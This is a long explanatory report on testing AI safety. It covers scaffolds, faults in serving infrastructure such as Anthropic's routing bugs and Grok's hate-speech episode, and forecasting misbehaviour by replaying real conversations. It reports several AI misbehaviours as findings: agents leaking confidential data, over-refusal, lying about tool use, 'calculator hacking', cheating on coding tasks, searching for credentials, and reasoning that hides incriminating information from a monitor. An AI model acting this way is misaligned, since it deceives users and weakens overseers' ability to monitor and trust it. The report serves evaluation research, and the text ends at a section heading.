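Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form to find out how much question format matters. The comparison included MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and a few of the control questions about AI.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
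|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Apart from the results on facts about AI, which come from only ten questions, the differences range from about 5 to 20 points. Which model looks best also depends on the format. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often on multiple-choice questions (57.1 percent, against 42.1 for Opus), but Opus did on open-ended ones (75.0 percent, against 60.0 for GPT-5.2).

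However, the scoring method changed along with the format. A program read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could have raised the open-ended scores even if the models behaved no differently. The drop on MMLU suggests the judge was not lenient on every benchmark, but each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so the judge may have been lenient on some and strict on others. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but a language model also did the audit. Nobody has yet had human graders score the answers without knowing which setup produced them, which would provide better evidence.

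Small faults in test software can look like real differences in safety. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras's scoring program counted the pronoun "I" in answers that began "I can determine that" as the letter of an answer option. Correcting this fault reduced the gap between two frameworks on the factual questions from 48 points to 15. In the same test, the program that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown", which at first looked like severe bias. Gringras found both faults by reading the raw prompts and responses.

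### Opposite effects in different models

Map-reduce appears to have almost no effect on sycophancy on average. The table shows the share of answers in which each model resisted the user's view. It omits Gemini because of the mix-up between versions.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
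| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Llama's rise and Opus's fall average to a 1-point rise. A company that used Opus and relied on the average would miss a large increase in sycophancy.

One possible explanation is that each model writes its own sub-questions, which determine what its workers read. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama in only a quarter. Opus resisted the user's view 46.0 percent of the time when it left these out, close to its score in direct calls, and 18.7 percent when it included them. For Llama, the figures were 35.8 and 12.4 percent. Map-reduce may therefore have kept the user's opinions from Llama's workers more often than from Opus's. Gringras noticed this pattern only afterwards,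 and the questions that led a model to mention politics may simply have been harder.

The study's variance figures seem to support worrying less about scaffolds. Scaffold type explains 0.5 percent of the variation in whether an answer was safe, while benchmark choice explains 15.1 percent. Someone surveying many models on a limited budget could reasonably conclude that adding benchmarks is more useful than adding scaffolds.

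But an effect can explain little variance and still matter a great deal. About 74 percent of all answers were safe, so the total variance is roughly 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The variance between the four setups' average scores is about 0.0009, less than half a percent of the total, even though one setup produces one additional unsafe answer for every 14 answers. The choice of model explains 1.5 percent, yet the five models with complete results scored between 67.0 and 85.2 percent in direct calls, a difference few buyers would call negligible. The benchmarks explain a large share mostly because some are much harder than others.

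A company releases a model in a particular scaffold, so it needs the test result for that combination. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four setups. Gringras concludes that every configuration needs its own test, and the evidence supports this for claims about a specific product. Combining the benchmarks into a single safety score would not avoid the problem. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

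Testing each setup properly takes many runs. With 500 questions per setup, a tester has an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in score from 90 to about 84 percent. To have the same chance of detecting a 2-point fall, the tester would need about 3,800 questions per setup, or fewer if they compare the two setups' answers to each question.

The study has other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Without its results, the loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Gringras built simple versions of the scaffolds for the study. The benchmarks do not cover deception or dangerous abilities. The models also only answered questions, so the study could not show what an agent does when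 it can delete a file or send an email.

### Deployed behaviour and capability ceilings

The right scaffold for a test depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about deployed behaviour, for example that a company's email assistant rarely leaks confidential data, testers need the scaffold the company uses. They need the strongest scaffold available if the claim is about a capability ceiling, for example that nobody could get a model to carry out a certain cyberattack, because attackers can choose their own scaffold.

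A weak scaffold can make an agent look safe only because the agent cannot do anything. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as office assistants, using simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. In a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, with no guidance on how to use the services, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of the ordinary tasks and did nothing harmful in the safety tasks. When it was also given guides to the services and a prompt with rules for working safely and thoroughly, Opus completed 63 percent of the ordinary tasks but did something harmful, such as leaking confidential data, in 23 percent of the safety runs. The interval around that 23 percent is wide, from 8 to 40 percent, but the rate of harm clearly rose.

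ClawsBench also counts the safety tasks that an agent completes without doing harm. This distinguishes a careful agent from one that does no harm only because it cannot do the task. Opus scored 0 percent without the guidance and 50 percent with it.

The scaffold can also affect harm directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted harmfully in 23 percent of safety runs in OpenClaw and 33 percent in Gemini CLI, Google's own coding scaffold. The team traced the difference to Gemini CLI's "fail-open" design, which lets actions through by default. Harm rates in Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI, were within 3 percentage points of those in OpenClaw.

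A flaw in the harness may also affect an agent in one scaffold but not in another. The simulated services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in OpenClaw because of this warning, but continued in Codex. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of harmful actions in OpenClaw, 7 percent, partly because it refused so often.

The scaffold also affects how well coding agents follow instructions. *ANCHOR* (2026) measures whether they follow the constraints that apply to a code repository. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5 percent in the OpenCode scaffold and 30.8 percent in the Cline scaffold, while Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. The best model differed between the two scaffolds, so a company that tested models in one and deployed in the other could easily choose the wrong model.

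Some auditors now test models inside the real product scaffold. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs alignment audits, which look for behaviour the developer did not intend, inside Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, using each scaffold's real system prompt and tools. Another model still writes the user's messages and the tools' responses, according to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, so the audits reproduce the product's interface but not the state of a real system behind it.

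Greater realism does not always change a test's result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied an auditing model with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. This made the audits harder to distinguish from real use but did not significantly change how often the tested models cheated on their coding tasks.

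For capability ceilings, it is tempting to assume that the strongest scaffold is the one the model's developer sells. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR compared two product scaffolds with its own generic ones:

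- Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate their uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 percent of the samples, about as often as a coin toss.
- GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions before each step and carries out the one it rates highest. Codex came out ahead in 14.5 percent of the samples.

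Neither difference was statistically significant. The product scaffolds are mainly for work with a person who checks in, but METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help even though there was no user to respond. METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case it had run short, which barely changed the result. But GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI tuned for coding, might have made better use of Codex than GPT-5 did.

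*TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of drug-research tasks, found a clearer advantage for a generic scaffold. Pi, a simple loop with three tools, beat Claude Code by 4.4 points and Codex by 5.5 points when running the same models. Switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in Pi raised scores by about as much, 4.6 points.

No single generic scaffold is strongest for every model either. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple ReAct loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap. The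 gap for GPT-5.5 was only 4 to 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

Starace cites earlier measurements by Pimpale and colleagues that show how far a weak setup can understate a model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified when testers made little effort to bring out its abilities, and 62.2 percent when they made more.

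To estimate the most a model can do, testers therefore have to try it in several scaffolds and report the best result. Chance will make the best of several scores slightly too high, but overestimating an ability is safer than underestimating it when testers claim that a model lacks it. Somebody may still build a better scaffold later, so METR treats its published time horizons as lower bounds.

Generic scaffolds are also useful for comparing models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in the same code and avoids product scaffolds because they change between releases, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. Such changes are also a reason to repeat a test that supports a claim about deployed behaviour, because once a company updates its scaffold or the software that serves the model, the old result describes a version that customers no longer use.

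Developers who sell direct access to a model have a harder problem, because their customers build scaffolds that the developers never see. Gringras recommends that these developers test the model both through direct calls and in at least one scaffold that breaks requests into parts. Testing Opus 4.6 only through direct calls would have missed a 15.5-point drop in its average safety score.

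## Failures in the software around a tested model

A scaffold is part of the software between a user and a language model. The company that runs the model also needs software to choose a server, run the model's arithmetic on particular chips and pick each word of the reply. The steps from request to reply make up the *serving path*. A fault in any step can change what users read, even if the model hasn't changed.

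### The path of a request

Suppose someone comes back from lunch and asks a coding assistant to finish a job it started that morning. The request goes through roughly these stages, although the order varies between products:

| Stage | What happens | What a test of the model alone may use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The product retrieves earlier messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning | A new conversation |
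| Prompt assembly | Software joins the system prompt, the memory and the new request into one text | A prompt that the testers wrote |
| Routing | A load balancer sends the text to one of many groups of servers | One known server |
| Computation | Chips calculate a probability for every possible next token | Other chips or settings |
| Token choice | A program picks one token, and the last two steps repeat until the reply is complete | A different program or less randomness |
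| Filters | Other software may block a harmful reply | No filter |

Leaving out the filter usually makes a test stricter, because filters exist to block harmful replies. The other substitutions can hide faults.

A single model may also be served in several ways. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access through its own API (an interface for other companies' programs) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, but a test on one setup is good evidence about another only if the two are equivalent.

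### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them as quality problems and reports no dangerous behaviour. They matter for safety testing because Anthropic's usual checks, which included safety evaluations, missed them.

| Fault | Models affected | Duration | Share of requests |
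|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the last repairs on 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet | Not published |
| A compiler error disrupted token choice | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

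Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. The routing software mistakenly sent some shorter requests to these servers, and a routine change to the load balancer on 29 August caused it to send many more. Routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's service, the share of affected requests peaked at 0.18 percent. Anthropic corrected the routing and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test on the correct server cannot detect this fault.

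*Corrupted text.* An incorrect setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious errors. Engineers restored the earlier setting and added a check for unexpected characters to the release process.

*Token choice.* The third fault began with an older one. Claude calculates next-token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped off the list of candidates. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix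 the cause.

The workaround had been hiding a second error. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reports that a short program that reproduced the error gave correct results when engineers ran it on ordinary processors. A test harness with the right model and code could therefore pass because it used a different chip or because debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and to 32-bit numbers for more of the steps, which made the service slightly less efficient.

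Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and gave the change to a small "canary" group. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' reports also conflicted because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

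Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which compare the output of a small piece of code with a known correct answer. The criticism is fair for the third fault. A unit test run on the production chips with an affected batch size could have caught it by comparing the approximate list of tokens with the exact one, however well Claude recovered afterwards. Unit tests would not have helped with the routing fault, where each server may have worked as intended.

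### From poor quality to unsafe replies

A model may recover less easily from a wrong first word in a reply than from a stray character in a program. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the model gives a 97 percent probability to a token that begins a refusal, 2 percent to "Sure" and 1 percent to everything else. If a software fault drops the most probable token, the reply begins with "Sure" two times in three. The model might still refuse in the next sentence, but only a test that includes the faulty software would show how often.

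Averages can almost completely hide this kind of fault. Suppose a model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests on the right servers and 10 percent on the wrong ones. The last column gives the number of test prompts needed, before and after the fault appears, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

| Share of requests on the wrong servers | Overall rate of compliance | Prompts needed per test |
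|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.07% | About 310,000 |
| 16% | 2.44% | About 1,300 |

If testers send prompts to each group of servers separately, they need only a little over 100 prompts per group, because they are comparing 1 percent with 10 percent. Separate figures also describe the risk better, because with sticky routing, a user on the wrong servers faces the 10 percent rate for most of a conversation, however low the average is.

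### Grok's obsolete instructions

A fault in prompt assembly appears to have caused much more serious harm in July 2025. On 8 July, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic comments and praised Hitler on the social network X, where users can call on it by typing "@grok" in a post. xAI blamed a change to code "upstream" of the bot and said this code was independent of the underlying language model.

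According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added obsolete instructions to Grok's input. Engineers removed lines experimentally and identified three that mattered. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok added hate speech to threads that already contained it.

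xAI did have a procedure for testing more than the model. It says that it first evaluates a new model alone, then connects it to the @grok software and tests it with the bot's own system prompt and tools, using a range of simulated X users. It did not explain whether it had run these tests on the update of 7 July. Even with the obsolete instructions in place, a test that asked only neutral questions might have passed, because the instructions did most harm in combination with hateful posts.

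Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. xAI then deleted the instructions, repeated its tests with simulations of the threads that had provoked the worst replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. It also promised to publish the new system prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes a post from Grok's account that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests an output filter.

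This explanation is the company's own, and outsiders could not inspect the code. An earlier, deliberate change might also have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

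xAI's statement that its other Grok services were unaffected supports the view that the cause lay outside the model. But those services may not have fed the model threads of hostile posts, so the comparison is weak. Both sets of instructions were late additions, and a test of the model with an older prompt would have missed the effect of either. It is also too generous to the model to treat the failure as independent of it. A few lines of instructions were enough to make it write hate speech, and testers could have discovered that weakness by trying it with permissive prompts.

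### Testing through the production endpoint

An endpoint is the address a program sends its requests to. If testers use the same endpoint as customers, their prompts go through whatever routing, chips and token-selection software the company has put behind it. But the testers have to pay for capacity on a live service and send harmful requests to it, and their results may vary with its load.

Testers also have to choose the right endpoint. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code and two related products worse, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected. Tests through the API would have missed the faults, which were in the products' settings, memory and prompts.

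Customers who buy access to a model from another company may not know which version they are getting. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared the output of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models with the output of the versions Meta released, and 11 deviated. Some deviated more than they would have if the provider had substituted a different model. A safety test on Meta's versions may therefore not describe these endpoints, though the deviation alone does not make them less safe.

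A dishonest provider can defeat some of these checks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if the test prompts look unusual, the provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one.

### Repeating tests after a configuration change

A company can rerun its safety tests whenever it changes a prompt, a setting or the serving software. Each rerun takes computing time and slows the release, so the burden grows with the number of changes. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

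Repeated tests can miss a problem if they cover too little. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

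Another change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A test session that is never idle for over an hour would not trigger the bug. The bug could erase a coding agent's conclusion that a folder was still in use, and the agent might then delete the folder.

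Someone also has to recognise that a change calls for a new test. The load-balancer adjustment of 29 August looked routine, and xAI's update was not a new model. Software can easily catch some of these changes by comparing the full text that reaches the model with the text in the last approved test. By xAI's account, that comparison would have revealed eleven additional instructions before Grok answered anyone.

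### Continuous checks on the live service

Some faults appear without any change that the tester knows about. *KBF* (2026) describes repeated checks of endpoints over 64 days, from March to May 2026, in which one of eleven reference endpoints drifted. The share of answers from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B that disagreed with its own baseline rose from 1.7 to 7.8 percent. With eleven endpoints, chance alone would produce a result that unusual about 23 percent of the time, but the same shift also appeared on the model's official API.

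A company can send fixed test prompts to every group of servers each day. This uses computing capacity that could otherwise serve customers, but with the invented rates above, little more than 100 prompts per group would reveal a large rise in harmful replies. Fixed prompts will still miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as a session resumed after lunch or a thread full of hate speech.

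Monitoring real conversations covers those settings, but it reduces privacy. It also requires a person or program to recognise the failure. Grok's posts were public and plainly offensive, and xAI stopped them within a day. Sonnet 4's routing fault affected private conversations in less obvious ways and lasted a month. Even fast monitoring detects a failure only after it has reached a user, which may be too late if an agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

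## Forecasting a model's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Companies can also look for failures before a release by replaying real conversations. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. This method, *deployment simulation*, tests the new model on messages from real users instead of testers' guesses at what users might write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with what those models later did in ChatGPT.

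### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
2. The new model answers the last message in each prefix, in a setup that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
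4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that checks the answers for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Unlike most safety tests, replaying real conversations produces a number that can later be checked against real use. It helps to use the same grader for the forecast and the later measurement, because a grader that is slightly too strict in one will usually be too strict in the other. The forecast can then match the later rate even if both misstate how often the model misbehaves.

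The replay stops after one answer, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded or what the model would have done next. In preliminary experiments, longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. It left out conversations with business customers and with people who had not agreed to this use of their data, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for these groups. The grader looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

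### Comparison with two simpler methods

OpenAI already tested its models with "challenging prompts", which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The team compared how well these prompts and deployment simulation predicted whether a kind of harmful content would become more or less common. Over the three releases, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92 percent) and challenging prompts for 7 (54 percent).

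The extremism category accounts for much of the gap. The challenging prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, which amounted to a prediction of no change, and the team counted this as an error for all three releases. Without extremism, replaying real conversations scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 of 10. If the smaller changes count too, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

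An even simpler way to forecast a rate is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
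| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the study does not support the team's main hypothesis that simulation would beat the old rate (p = 0.66).

The average depends on how the team scored the forecasts. If the grader flags *K* of *N* answers and the forecast rate is *p*, the penalty per answer is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*. The penalty is high when the forecast makes the observed count improbable, and mistakes about common behaviours tend to add the most to the penalty. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts and lost further on calculator hacking.

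The old model's rate was a good forecast in many categories because the rate barely changed between the two models. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate to the new model's actual rate in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where it changed less. The simulation's better results on large changes are encouraging because those changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before a release which categories will have them.

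OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the three releases, and a correlation of 0.91 between the forecasts and the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the old rates are used as the forecast.

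The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them six weeks later after improving the replay software, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. It later corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made its own method look worse. The simulation still estimated rates better than challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat that result as confirmed because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

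### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which was possible only after the release. That gives three rates for each behaviour:

- *F*, the forecast, comes from GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations.
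- *S* comes from GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from its own conversations, in the replay setup.
- *R* is GPT-5.4's real rate in ChatGPT.

The *environment error* is *S*/*R*. The model and the mix of conversations are the same in both, so the setup must cause any difference beyond chance. The *prefix error* is *F*/*S*, where only the conversations differ. Their product is the full error:

*F*/*R* = (*S*/*R*) × (*F*/*S*)

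Williams and colleagues express each error as a factor of at least one, so forecasts of half and twice the real rate are both 2-fold errors. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the setup halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast matches the real rate by luck.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

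The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast also implied that the behaviour had fallen to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, when it had more than tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

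The prefix error was at most about 2.5-fold, so the environment error for calculator hacking must have been at least 21/2.5, or about 8-fold. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay would have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000.

The team suspects that environment error arose mainly because the replays generated answers with different software from the live product, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected. A developer can look for such a mismatch before a release by replaying the *old* model on its own conversations and comparing the result with that model's known rate of misbehaviour. For calculator hacking, the replay of GPT-5.2 should have given about 11 cases per 100,000.

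The team has reason to find the breakdown encouraging, because engineers can usually fix a replay setup more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month. But the 2.5-fold figure comes from a single release in which ChatGPT's users and features changed fairly little. If a new model comes with a new tool, old conversations contain no requests that use it, and the prefix error could be much larger. For a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation, but the variation still suggests that developers should use the most recent conversations they have.

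### New failures, rare failures and public data

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team later ran its automated audit on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and one the team already knew about.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team had calculated that a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286 percent should appear about 20 times in about 700,000 answers, with about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. A new behaviour above that rate is therefore unlikely if the audit always detects behaviours that appear at least 10 times. The team assumed the audit is this sensitive but has barely tested that assumption.

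Replays are a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case, while a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 cases daily. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and still relies on testers who try to provoke rare failures.

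Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of those conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for conversations at least two years old. However, in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little that resembles an agent's work.

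### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times before it finishes an answer. It reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other services, all of which may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore replaced the tools with a language model that writes what each tool would probably have returned. This tool simulator does the job of an emulator in a spacecraft test. The team gave it four aids:

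- *The original session.* If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also repeat failures such as a service outage, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- *The code as it was.* The simulator has a copy of the files from the time of the conversation, in a container. It can run the agent's commands there if they don't need a network.
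- *Past tool results.* A searchable database contains what real tools returned in other sessions.
- *Read-only connections.* The simulator can look things up in network services but cannot change them.

The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.5 replayed sessions that had originally used GPT-5.4. A *discriminator*, a version of GPT-5.4 instructed to act as a judge, received the start of a session with two endings and had to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6 percent of cases without the aids and in 49.5 percent with all four.

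That score means one judge could not tell the simulated tools from real ones, which is weaker than showing that they behave alike. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so the judge may miss the simulator's mistakes. The team had also spent eight rounds adjusting the simulator to fool the judge and the judge to detect simulated output, so a different judge might do better.

A simulated tool result can also look real but be wrong. Suppose an agent checks when somebody last used a folder. "Yesterday" and "two years ago" are equally believable, but the agent is likely to delete the folder only if the answer is "two years ago". Forecasting how often that happens requires a simulator that gives the true answer, or at least gives each answer as often as the real tool would.

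The judge's average score can also hide the sessions that matter. If the simulator were obviously fake in 1 session out of 1,000, the score would change by at most 0.05 percentage points. Serious misbehaviour is about that rare, and it may occur in those same sessions. Testing is most needed when the new agent does something the old one never did, but that is also when the original session is least useful to the simulator.

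Comparing the misbehaviour itself gives better evidence about environment error, because the forecast is about rates of misbehaviour. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 with simulated tools, its rates were close to those in its real sessions, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars".

### The replay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued the same sessions in the real Codex scaffold with its real system prompt, while a language model simulated the tools. A monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

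| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at grade 3 (none reached 4) | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. The counts were small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 30 to 69 percent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

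The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour and overstated the reduction. Astra also mentioned more often than Sol that it might be in a test, but the reduction was about 57 percent in tasks where neither model mentioned this.

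A judge picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6 percent of the time. The earlier figure of 49.5 percent came from an older judge model, so the two are not comparable. Because both models used the same simulator, a flaw that affects them equally would not change which one looks safer. But a flaw may not affect both models equally. In the model car test, the simulator's errors ran in opposite directions for the two driving programs.

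### The harm that live tools can do

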